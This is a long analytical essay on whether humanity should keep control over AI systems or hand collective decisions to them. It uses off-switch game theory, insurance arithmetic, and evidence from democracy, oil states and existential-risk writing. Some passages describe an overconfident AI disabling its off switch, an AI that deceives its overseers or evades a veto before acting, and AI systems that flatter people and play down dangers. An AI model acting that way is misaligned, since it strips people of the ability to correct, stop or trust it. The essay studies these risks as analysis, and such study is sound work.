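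The result changes if the robot is certain what the person wants, because it then has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes that is the right result. As they point out, it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where people communicate their preferences to the robot. If people are not fully rational, only a robot that is uncertain about those preferences will leave its off switch enabled.

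Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their model, a person would refuse 42 per cent of the good plans in the example and approve 27 per cent of the bad ones. This is poor judgement by most standards, but it would still raise the expected value from 2 to about 3.

A system decides whether to keep its off switch based on its own estimates, but the veto's value to people depends on how good the system's plans actually are. Suppose that 80 per cent of the plans are good, that the system puts the figure at 99 per cent, and that the person judges plans wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The system calculates that the veto lowers the expected value from 9.6 to 8.9, so it disables the switch. The veto would actually have raised the expected value from 2 to 6.6, so an overconfident system could remove control that people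 would benefit from keeping.

Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system that uncertain would be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as requiring "a fine balance" between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

### The price of keeping control

In the invented example, keeping control gives a life satisfaction of 7 and the handover gives 8, so the insurance costs 1 point a year. Now suppose that the AI systems fail beyond repair with probability p, leaving people at 1. The expected score after the handover is:

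8 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 8 − 7p

This is below 7 if p exceeds 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Even with a yearly risk of only 0.5 per cent, the chance that the systems have failed passes 1/7 in year 31. From then on, people can expect to be worse off in any given year than if they had kept control. But because of the early gains, their expected total satisfaction from the start remains higher with the handover until year 63.

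Someone who gives extra weight to harm will object much sooner. Compared with keeping control, the handover brings a benefit of 1 if it works and a harm of 6 if it fails. If each unit of harm counts twice as much as a unit of benefit, the handover is worse once p exceeds 1/13. At a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, this happens in year 16.

The comparison so far assumes that people who keep control never cause a disaster themselves. If they cause an equally bad one with probability q, keeping control has an expected score of 7 − 6q, and the handover is worse only when 7p − 6q exceeds 1.

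| Chance that people in control bring about the disaster (q) | Handover is worse if its chance of failure (p) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% |

If the two risks are equal, the handover is never worse than keeping human control. The insurance argument therefore works only if human control is considerably safer than AI control; it isn't enough for AI control to be dangerous. There is some historical evidence about both risks, but none of it comes from societies run by AI.

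The assumption that a failure is "beyond repair" also matters a great deal. Suppose that after a failure people have a 50 per cent chance of taking control back and returning to 7. If we ignore the bad years in between, the handover is worse only if p exceeds 1/4, and it is never worse if recovery is certain. Most of the insurance therefore comes from being able to take decisions back, and people can keep that ability without making every decision themselves. This is close to Pettit's idea of virtual control, though here the only reason for wanting it is that it protects how people feel.

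### Waiting before a handover

People who keep control can also hand it over later. Suppose the AI systems are equally likely to be sound and never fail, or to have a flaw that gives them a 24 per cent chance of failing straight after the handover. The average risk is 12 per cent, so an immediate handover has an expected score of 7.16, slightly better than keeping control for good.

But suppose ten years of testing would reveal whether the systems had the flaw. People could spend those years at 7 and then hand over control only if the systems were sound, which would give them an average of 7.5 from then on. Over 50 years, waiting would produce 370 points, compared with 358 for an immediate handover. Waiting would still produce more even if testing took 33 years.

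Waiting longer doesn't help if testing can't reveal the flaw. A system might behave well while people can still remove it and fail only afterwards. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues more generally that delay is better than acting now only if people expect to have better information when they decide later, or expect the action to become more beneficial. It adds that reversibility comes in degrees and that delay often reduces the benefits.

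Some of the losses from waiting are irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or easily undo the warming that results from waiting. Likewise, if AI systems would have cured a disease ten years sooner, waiting means that people die from it in the meantime.

Both sides of the debate on AI regulation therefore appeal to option value. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses it to argue against regulating too early. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, use it to argue that governments should act now to keep their options open. It matters more which step would be harder to undo. Parliaments can repeal a bad law, though they may be slow, whereas people in the example can't reverse the handover.

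Society can adopt a technology gradually, rather than fully now or not at all until later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, in an economic model, that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the technology's risks over time. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a project that can pass back and forth between an AI system and a human. The human becomes more likely to take over after incidents under the AI system, and the AI system becomes more likely to get the project back after a quiet period under the human. In 4,096 simulated runs from each starting point, this arrangement scored about 4.5 points higher than permanent AI control and 1.4 points higher than permanent human control. The scores depend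 on how much weight the project's quality gets relative to risk and human effort. Because the human could always take over again, the result supports reversible delegation but is little evidence about irreversible handovers.

### Why yearly surveys miss the risk

Keeping control lowers a country's survey score every year, but the benefit shows only if the AI systems fail, and only to someone who can compare the two outcomes. If the yearly risk of failure is 0.5 per cent, there is an 86 per cent chance that 30 years will pass without one. During that time, a country that had handed over control would score 8 every year, while a neighbour that had kept it would score 7. The neighbour would look badly governed, much as a household that pays for fire insurance looks poorer than an uninsured one as long as neither has a fire.

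If many countries handed over control separately, statisticians could learn from the failures. A hundred independent handovers, each with this risk, would at first produce about one failure every two years. But if every country used the same AI systems, a single flaw could cause every handover to fail at once, with no earlier failures to learn from.

A statistics office could subtract the expected loss from each year's score, much as an insurer sets money aside before any fire breaks out. To do this, it would need an estimate of p, which life satisfaction surveys can't provide. People's worries about the systems might lower their scores a little, but people who trusted a dangerous system would report the same 8 as people who trusted a safe one.

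### Whether the risk itself is a harm

If being exposed to a risk is itself a harm, the handover harms people even if the systems never fail. Philosophers test this idea with "pure" risks, which never materialize and which the people exposed never know about. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson gives the example of Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and dies of something else without learning of the condition. The question is whether having the condition made her worse off.

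A hedonist must say the condition did not harm her, because it never affected how she felt. Stefánsson says it could have harmed her, since a harm can be a setback to a legitimate interest, and people have an interest in being safe as well as in feeling safe.

He is replying to the philosopher Thomas Rowe, who questions where such a risk exists. In one of Rowe's cases, a woman aims a revolver at a man on a park bench and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber holds a bullet when it actually holds a blank. The risk exists only in her mind, so it is hard to see how it could set back his interests.

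In another case, a lottery machine will fire a gun at the man if ball 13 comes up, but a perfect predictor knows the ball will not come up. Nobody looking after the man's interests would then pay to have the machine switched off, so Rowe concludes that the risk isn't a harm.

Stefánsson answers by defining risk as the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign if they knew every relevant fact that anyone could know. A risk in this sense depends on the world, as temperature does, and can set back someone's interests without their knowing. If perfect prediction is possible and the ball won't come up, there is no risk.

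This answer is consistent, but it implies less risk than one might expect. How developers trained an AI system may already determine whether it will turn against people. If an ideal reasoner could tell which from its inner workings, the probability would be close to 0 or 1, even though the best human experts put it at 12 per cent. People living under a system that would not turn against them would never have been at risk in Stefánsson's sense, however reckless it was to hand over control.

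Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most, so any general moral importance it has must come from something else. If so, a reckless handover of control could wrong people without making them worse off. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, concedes that most writers deny that exposure to risk is a harm, but defends the view that risks can be harmful because people don't want them. On that view, the handover would harm people who wanted a safe future, but not people who were happy to take the risk.

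Anyone who counts exposure to risk as a harm has to avoid double counting. The calculation above already subtracts 7p for the chance of failure, so subtracting more for exposure to that chance makes sense only if security is good for people in some further way. For decisions about whether to hand over control, the expected loss is enough to support the insurance argument, whether or not the risk is also a harm.

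### Secure functionings

A welfare measure can include security without treating every risk as a harm. Wolff and de-Shalit, in *Disadvantage* (2007), revise the capability approach to focus on a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". Two people may eat equally well today, but one is worse off if she could lose her income next month. In a later reply to Nussbaum, who calls the idea "capability security", Wolff and de-Shalit explain that people need to be able to sustain a level of functioning and to be free from worry about losing it.

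After a handover, one of these two requirements can be met without the other, because people may trust systems that are about to fail. A measure of secure functioning therefore needs outside evidence about how long the good conditions are likely to last, as well as questions about whether people are worried.

For example, a government might count people's wellbeing as secure if it has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying above 5 over a given period. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the handover just passes over ten years, at 95.1 per cent, but fails over twenty, at 90.5 per cent. The handover could fail this test from its first day, even while life satisfaction surveys showed a large gain. The result depends heavily on the period chosen, and officials who wanted the handover to pass could choose a short one.

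Wolff and de-Shalit also describe "corrosive" disadvantages, such as drug addiction or homelessness, which tend to damage other parts of a person's life, and "fertile" functionings, which tend to improve them. They suggest that a supportive network of friends may be fertile. Collective control might be another, since people who have it can use it to protect their health, income and friendships. Whether losing it would be corrosive would depend on how well the AI systems protected those things instead.

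### When control fails or people misuse it

People may lose control in exactly the situations where they need it, just as insurance is useless if the disaster also bankrupts the insurer. An AI system that was about to do something terrible might first disable the off switch or deceive the people holding it into thinking nothing was wrong.

In the veto example, the value of the veto depends on when it fails. Suppose it works perfectly when available, but is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are random, the veto raises the plan's value to 7.7. If they all occur when the plan is bad, the value is 6.5. A veto that is unavailable 20 per cent of the time, always when the plan is bad, adds no value because every bad plan goes ahead. Tests in ordinary conditions could find no failures, so an engineer would have to test the veto under the conditions in which the system had most reason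 to evade it.

People may also use their control badly, so keeping options open for people in the future can allow them to do harm. The theorem that waiting to learn can't hurt on average assumes that whoever decides later will choose the better option. In the forest example, if a logging company gained control of the decision and cleared the forest whatever scientists found, waiting would be worth only 140, less than clearing it at once.

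The person with the veto sometimes makes an honest mistake, but may also gain from a plan that is bad for everyone else. A ruler who can switch off AI systems might use that power to stop them from protecting his opponents. Spreading control among many people makes such misuse less likely, but it can slow their response to an emergency. Misuse raises q, which weakens the argument for keeping control, but it defeats the argument only if AI control would be nearly as safe or safer.

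### Other safeguards

If control matters only as insurance, people should be willing to exchange it for any safeguard that works equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn what people want only from the person with the off switch. If it had another way to learn this, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out what people want and then decide for itself.

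If a second AI system held the veto and erred only 2 per cent of the time, the plan's value would be about 7.7, compared with 6.6 if a person held it and erred 10 per cent of the time. On the insurance argument, people would then be better off giving up the veto. Anyone who still thought people had lost something important would have to value control for another reason, such as autonomy or freedom from domination.

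One practical reply is that the second system might share the first one's flaws. Suppose it wrongly stopped only 2 per cent of good plans but approved half the bad ones, because the same developers had trained both systems on similar data. The plan's value would then be about 4.8, and the less accurate human would be the better safeguard. People could also use both the human and the second system, and keep the power to replace the system if it proved unreliable. But these are reasons to keep control only until someone builds a reliably independent safeguard.

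## Evidence on whether power protects welfare

Someone who values control only as insurance needs a reason to expect that people's lives get worse when they lose power. No society has yet handed its collective decisions to AI systems, so the evidence comes from human governments, some of which have depended on their citizens much more than others have.

### Why rulers have needed people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep states and economies working in their interests both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because neither can run without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

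A state that depends on skilled workers and their taxes has a reason to build schools, and one that depends on a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join a coup. All these reasons would weaken if AI systems did the work and operated the weapons, and taxes on AI companies funded the state. The state could still pay everyone an income, but people would depend on it for that income when it no longer needed their work, taxes or military service.

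*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil or minerals. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that this happens because powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, and a ruler with an oil field needs fewer people to bring in money. They expect AI to have the same effect. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state with no use for educated workers would have little reason to pay those teachers.

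In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine suggest watching for state budgets that start to resemble those of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent. They think AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it keeps improving and never runs out, which would give a state less reason to develop other sources of income.

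Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion worth of minerals, but where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for their explanation. Those minerals are still in the ground, so they have not funded the state, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, attributes the country's troubles to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

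### Elections and famine

If rulers look after people who can threaten their hold on power, elected governments should serve people better than unelected ones. Sen made the best-known claim of this kind, that famines don't happen in functioning democracies. *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross, 2006) describes his two reasons. Famines don't kill rulers, but elections let the victims and their neighbours punish a government that allowed one. A free press also brings news of hunger from remote areas that officials in a dictatorship might prefer to hide.

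Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin point to deadly food crises under elected governments, including those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these were fragile democracies, or that too few people died for the crises to count as famines. But if they tighten the definition of "famine" or "democracy" after each apparent counterexample, the claim becomes hard to test.

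A more important limit, which Sen himself noticed, is that Indian voters could punish a government for a sudden disaster but put much less pressure on it over routine hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India, which had avoided major famines since independence, had 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had with China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years or so, that added up to more deaths than China's great famine of 1958–61. If AI systems failed people gradually, voting might protect them just as weakly.

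### Infant deaths

Most statistical research on democracy and welfare uses infant or child mortality, because early deaths are concentrated in the poorest families and countries record them in comparable ways. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) reports that democracies had lower infant mortality than dictatorships at every level of development between 1950 and 1990. The same was true from 1990 to 1997, although the gap was somewhat smaller.

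Ross argues that comparisons of democracies and dictatorships are biased because dictatorships with good records often don't publish the data researchers need. Between 1970 and 2000, child mortality fell by 47 per cent in the dictatorships with the most gaps in their data and by 39 per cent in the others. One influential study also left out six rich oil dictatorships, where infant mortality had fallen by 82 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in all other dictatorships. After correcting for missing data, lasting differences between countries and worldwide improvements in health, Ross finds that democracy has little or no effect on infant and child mortality.

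Ross also looked at 44 countries that became democracies between 1970 and 1999. Infant mortality fell by 7.4 per cent in the five years after the change, but it had fallen by 10.7 per cent in the five years before. Democracies spend more on health and education, but Ross suggests that the money mainly benefits middle- and upper-income families, who switch from private clinics to public ones while the poor get no more care than before. If he is right, the poor may have gained a vote without gaining much power, so his results don't show that power is useless to those who have it.

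Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, reaches a more favourable result. Kudamatsu used surveys of women's past births to compare babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation, rather than comparing countries. A working paper covering 28 African countries put the fall in infant mortality at 1.8 percentage points, or 18 per cent of the average rate. The published estimate, which allows for changes in income, war and foreign aid, is 1.2 points, or 12 per cent. Other reforms that came with democracy could still explain part of this fall.

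With a couple of exceptions, infant mortality did not fall in this way where a dictator won multiparty elections or where the leader changed undemocratically. This suggests that elections protect people only if voters can use them to remove the government. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, citizens still vote but AI systems make the real decisions, so elections would probably not protect them.

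In a newer study, Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026) find that democracy in Africa also narrowed the infant mortality gap between twins, who are more likely to die, and babies born singly, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Better access to basic public services is a plausible reason.

Ross, who had found little benefit in 2006, later studied 61 countries separately with Ramos and Flores in *Where has democracy helped the poor?* (2020). They compared child deaths in each country with the number projected if the trend before democracy had continued. The average effect was close to zero, but results varied widely between countries. Deaths were lower than projected in 21 countries and higher in eight, with no measurable difference in the other 32. Madagascar had 29 per cent fewer deaths than projected, while Chile had almost 50 per cent more.

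The projections are least reliable where child mortality had been falling fast. Child mortality becomes harder to reduce as it gets lower, so a slowdown after democratisation may have other causes. Ramos and colleagues could not explain the differences between countries by corruption, income, press freedom, foreign aid or armed conflict. These results therefore do not show which societies would suffer most from losing power.

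The near-zero average is also weaker evidence against the insurance argument than it seems, because 61 transitions to democracy may include too few disasters to show how much the power to remove a government helps when disaster threatens.

### Adult health and foreign aid

The results for adults are more favourable to democracy. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, compared 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 with weighted averages of 55 countries that stayed autocratic. They chose the weights so that each average resembled the democratising country in income, education, child mortality and other respects. After ten years of democracy, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effect of HIV, was 3 per cent higher than in the comparison averages. A 15-year-old who could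 otherwise expect to live another 55 years would gain about 20 months.

All 15 countries remained democratic until at least 2015. This could exaggerate the benefit, because new democracies where health declined might have been more likely to collapse and drop out of the comparison.

Bollyky and colleagues also scored 170 countries on their accumulated experience of democracy. Within countries, changes in this score explained 22 per cent of the variation in deaths from cardiovascular disease, more than national income did. When they removed free and fair elections from the score, its association with deaths from injuries and non-communicable diseases disappeared. Like Kudamatsu's result, this suggests that the benefit comes from elections in particular.

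Welfare has nevertheless improved greatly under some undemocratic governments. Life expectancy rose by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016 in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda, with a great deal of foreign aid. When critics objected that Rwanda's president had won re-election with 98.7 per cent of the vote, a former health minister replied that the true measure of democracy was education, health and security rather than elections. An AI government could likewise point to such improvements to defend the handover of control from humans.

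Bollyky and colleagues attribute the difference between adults and children to what donors fund. Aid agencies have concentrated on infectious diseases and on the health of mothers and children, so even a dictator who doesn't need poor people's support gets money and encouragement to keep their babies alive. Heart disease treatment is expensive and has attracted less aid, so it depends more on whether a government has to answer to its own citizens.

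### Oil money and political power

Research on oil tests whether rulers serve their people less when their money comes from elsewhere. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil states may differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make a country more authoritarian.

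A later reanalysis of their data found that this was correct up to the 1970s, but that oil had been a serious obstacle to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments in developing countries captured it in the 1970s. If this explains the change, oil does little harm to democracy until its revenue frees the government from needing its citizens' money. The effect of AI would similarly depend on how much of its profits reached the state.

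People also seem more likely to share in oil wealth if they already control their government when the money arrives. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an efficient and honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

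Losing democracy doesn't always reduce welfare. Most studies find that oil states have worse health and education than other countries, but Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that many of these studies adjust for income per head. Because oil raises income, the adjustment compares a poor country that has struck oil with countries that became rich by other means and usually have better schools and hospitals. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and education on average.

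### Why Oman's rulers built schools

Eibl and Hertog ask why some oil dictators are generous. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per head, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, and most of the population remained extremely poor.

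Oil revenue alone did not lead Oman's government to spend much on health or education. Sultan Said, who was in power when the oil revenue began, spent 75 per cent of the 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He thought schooling led to revolt, and told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people. By 1970, a left-wing insurgency was threatening to spread from the south to the whole country. Said's son Qaboos overthrew him that year with British support, believing that development was the way to prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 to 68 in three years.

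Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation worldwide by comparing states in which a mass movement threatened to overthrow the government with similar states that faced no such threat. Among oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat began, though the results for primary schools were mixed. They found no consistent benefit in countries without oil, whose governments had less money to spend, or in countries where the rebels wanted only to break away.

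Omanis couldn't vote out either sultan, but by 1970 enough of them were willing to fight that the government feared them. This supports the insurance argument if "control" includes the power to rebel. It also suggests that an AI government would have less reason to be generous if it had nothing to fear from people.

Oman defeated the rebels by 1976, yet its people's health continued to improve for decades. According to Eibl and Hertog, welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Drago and Laine are less confident, arguing that a ruler who gave in to a threat can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Oman's experience can't settle this, because its rulers could still face another rebellion after defeating the first.

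Citizens of the richer Gulf monarchies have high incomes and little political control, so they are probably the closest real case to the handover column. But their benefits are not guaranteed, and Gulf governments have begun to introduce new taxes and reduce subsidies. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending, and found a clear order of priorities. Qatar's rulers may well take these preferences into account, but citizens can't vote them out if they don't.

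Most residents of Qatar are foreign workers with no political power and far weaker claims on the oil money. A survey limited to citizens would therefore make life without political power look better than it is for most residents. It also would not show whether people under AI rule would be more like the citizens or the foreign workers.

### The aristocrats who stayed rich

Industrialisation is a more encouraging precedent. Before it, landowning aristocrats held most of the wealth and political power in many societies. They lost that dominance over the next century or two, but many stayed rich or became richer by investing in industry. Most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Some writers expect something similar for people in an economy dominated by AI.

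Suppose people own 100 of a total wealth of 200, and the total then grows to 20,000 while their part grows to 1,000. Their share falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, but they are ten times as rich. Whether they live ten times as well depends on prices. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, people could afford only half as much of either as before.

Aristocrats had some protection against this because they already owned the land that railways, mines and growing cities needed. They also shared an interest in secure property rights with the industrialists who displaced them, since a government that could seize estates could also seize factories. Their political power declined slowly as well. In Britain, the House of Lords could block most legislation until 1911, long after industry had overtaken farming.

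These protections failed in Russia, where the revolutionary government confiscated the estates in 1917 and many landowners fled or died. The comparison supports the insurance argument at least as much as it undermines it, because the aristocrats who prospered had kept some influence or lived under rulers with reasons to respect their property.

AI systems that owned property and wanted secure laws might have reasons to protect human property too. But a legal system can protect one group's property and not another's. Settler governments in North America enforced contracts among settlers while taking land from Indigenous peoples. If AI systems also ran the courts and the police, people would need another way to make them enforce human claims.

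Property also protects only those who have it. Someone who owns shares in AI companies may be in a position like an aristocrat's, but most people live mainly on their wages. They more closely resemble the handloom weavers of nineteenth-century Britain, whose earnings collapsed when factories adopted power looms. Many weavers' children found other work because the growing economy still needed human labour, but an economy run by AI might not need it.

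### Whether the danger depends on misaligned AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that humans as a whole would keep their wealth even if they earned no wages. If AI systems couldn't own property, all income would go to the humans who own capital. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

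The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI, whose aims differ from what people want, or leave a small group of humans in charge. If the AI were aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask it for honest warnings and would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. The notes include a guess that a future in which aligned AI still leaves *all* humans without power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

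This is a good objection to the claim that every human would lose influence, but most people could still lose theirs. The notes acknowledge that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose work had no economic value. If a few hundred people owned the AI systems and needed nobody else, everyone else could end up like ordinary citizens of Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president monopolises the oil money.

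The notes also include an attempt at the strongest case for the opposing view. With about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, each might gain customers by selling systems that flatter people and play down long-term dangers. People could then adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, while those who resisted lost money and status. The AI systems wouldn't need to seek power, but they would have to be less than honest, so the case still depends on mild misalignment.

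If alignment succeeds, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, according to the notes, because people are often selfish and incompetent. In the insurance calculation, the risk of disaster would then be low under AI and higher under human control. Also according to the notes, if people lose influence gradually, they could use AI's help to respond as problems appear. That is reasonable as long as they can still take back the decisions they have handed over, but it wouldn't help if a step looked harmless and turned out to be irreversible.

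### Rulers who don't need anyone

Every ruler in this evidence was human and needed other humans. Equatorial Guinea's president, for example, needs loyal guards and people to operate the oil wells. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government of AI systems might not depend on people in this way, so people could fare worse under it than they have under human rulers.

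The danger may also be smaller than we would infer from these rulers, because developers can try to train an AI system to value people's welfare whether or not it needs them. Nobody designed the rulers to care about their subjects, and dictators usually get power by wanting it and defeating their rivals. If developers succeeded, people's loss of bargaining power would matter much less. Their chance of success depends on the training, so we can't estimate it from studies of oil states.

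Foreign aid may be the closest thing to evidence of a powerful party helping people it doesn't need. Donor countries gain little from Ugandan or Rwandan children as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, yet their money has contributed to large increases in life expectancy. However, the 2003 study of infant mortality found that aid reduced deaths in democracies but not in dictatorships, so recipients' power over their own governments may have affected how much it helped. Donors also decide which needs to meet. They paid for vaccines but largely neglected heart disease, and the patients had no vote in the donor countries.

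## Future people, AI welfare and lost potential

The studies of human governments follow people for a few decades at most, but a permanent handover would affect everyone who lived after it, most of whom have not been born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10 million billion human lives are still to come. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that total. A measure that counts everyone equally, whenever they live, therefore depends almost entirely on people who cannot be surveyed because they do not yet exist.

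### Losing a better future

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The precipice* (2020) similarly describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could happen if humans die out, if civilisation collapses and never recovers, or if civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". The loss in each case is the difference between the future that happens and the best one people could have reached.

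By this standard, a handover could be a catastrophe even if nobody's welfare fell. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about an economy in which almost all activity serves AI operations, such as huge calculations that mean nothing to people. They say this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life stayed at today's level. In their example, resources are wasted and people also lose the power to direct them. If the AI systems spent the resources on something worthwhile, only the loss of power would remain, and someone who measures potential by how good the outcome is would not count that loss.

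A comfortable handover may not be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom requires such a catastrophe to be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People whose life satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 have not been crushed in any ordinary sense. But he also includes futures in which a technologically advanced civilisation achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and can't correct this. One of his examples contains vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient. The two passages are consistent only if "reduction" means a shortfall from what life could have been. Ord's phrase "little or no value" is harder to apply to people who rate their lives at 8.

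### A certain 8 or a chance of 10

Suppose the handover keeps life satisfaction at 8 permanently. If people keep control, satisfaction starts at 7. There is a probability r that they will later raise it to 10 and keep it there, and otherwise it stays at 7.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such catastrophes by lost potential or by lost expected value, and the choice matters here. People who keep control could reach 10, so the handover destroys some potential however small r is. It lowers expected satisfaction in the long run only if:

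7 + 3r > 8

So r must exceed 1/3. A one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 10 is a form of potential, but it would be a poor reason to turn down a guaranteed 8.

The period measured also matters. Suppose r is 1/2 and any improvement would take a century to arrive. People who kept control would be 100 points behind by then, and would catch up by an average of half a point a year afterwards. Their expected total would overtake the handover's only after 300 years. If later years counted for less, at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, r would have to exceed 91 per cent for keeping control to be better over any period. Bostrom avoids this result by assuming that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it.

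People who keep control might also cause the disaster in the insurance calculation, which leaves satisfaction at 1 permanently. If the probability of that is q, keeping control is better in the long run only if r, the chance of reaching 10, exceeds 1/3 + 2q. If q is 10 per cent, r must exceed about 53 per cent. If q is above about 22 per cent, no value of r is high enough, because q and r can't add up to more than 1. The AI systems in this version never fail, so people don't need control as protection against them. The only reason to keep it is that people might create a better future than the systems would.

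That case also assumes that AI systems would never improve on 8. If they were as likely to reach 10 as people were, the handover would be better for any r below 1. So a defender of human control has to explain why the systems would stop at 8. One possible reason is that they would permanently serve the idea of a good life that people had when they handed over control. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.

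For this reason, Bostrom thinks humanity should preserve and improve its ability to recognise what is valuable and its power to act accordingly. He wants people to gain knowledge, technology and the ability to cooperate without corrupting their values. AI systems could help with much of this while people kept the power to decide, though people could still decide badly.

### How much a pleasant future might miss

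On a scale from 0 to 10, the handover can fall short by at most 2 points. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that a pleasant future could fall short of its potential by far more. He thinks that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that the future would then be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be.

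If those figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if catastrophe is avoided would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, explain what such percentages mean. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and value other futures in between by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of the best feasible future.

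Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this scale to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, who live in peace and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They conclude that most plausible moral views would rate many such futures below 0.5, even though most of us would not risk extinction to get something better.

One reason is size. If value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because it could affect 20 billion galaxies. Another is that a single serious flaw might spoil an otherwise excellent future. To illustrate, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate a society's value by multiplying several factors, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors, a society that scored 0.8 on each would have a value of only 0.33. If the scores were random, each would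 average 0.5, but their product would average about 0.03.

The handover lowers the value of the future much more when factors are multiplied than when they are added with weights, as in objective lists. If people's share in collective decisions were one of the factors, the handover would reduce it to 0 and make the entire future worthless, however happy everyone was. Few people would accept that, which is a reason either to leave the share out or to doubt that the factors multiply.

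Critics also object that the model can't produce a negative value, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. They add that its results depend heavily on the number of factors, and that any particular number is hard to justify. With ten random factors instead of five, the average value falls from 0.03 to 0.001.

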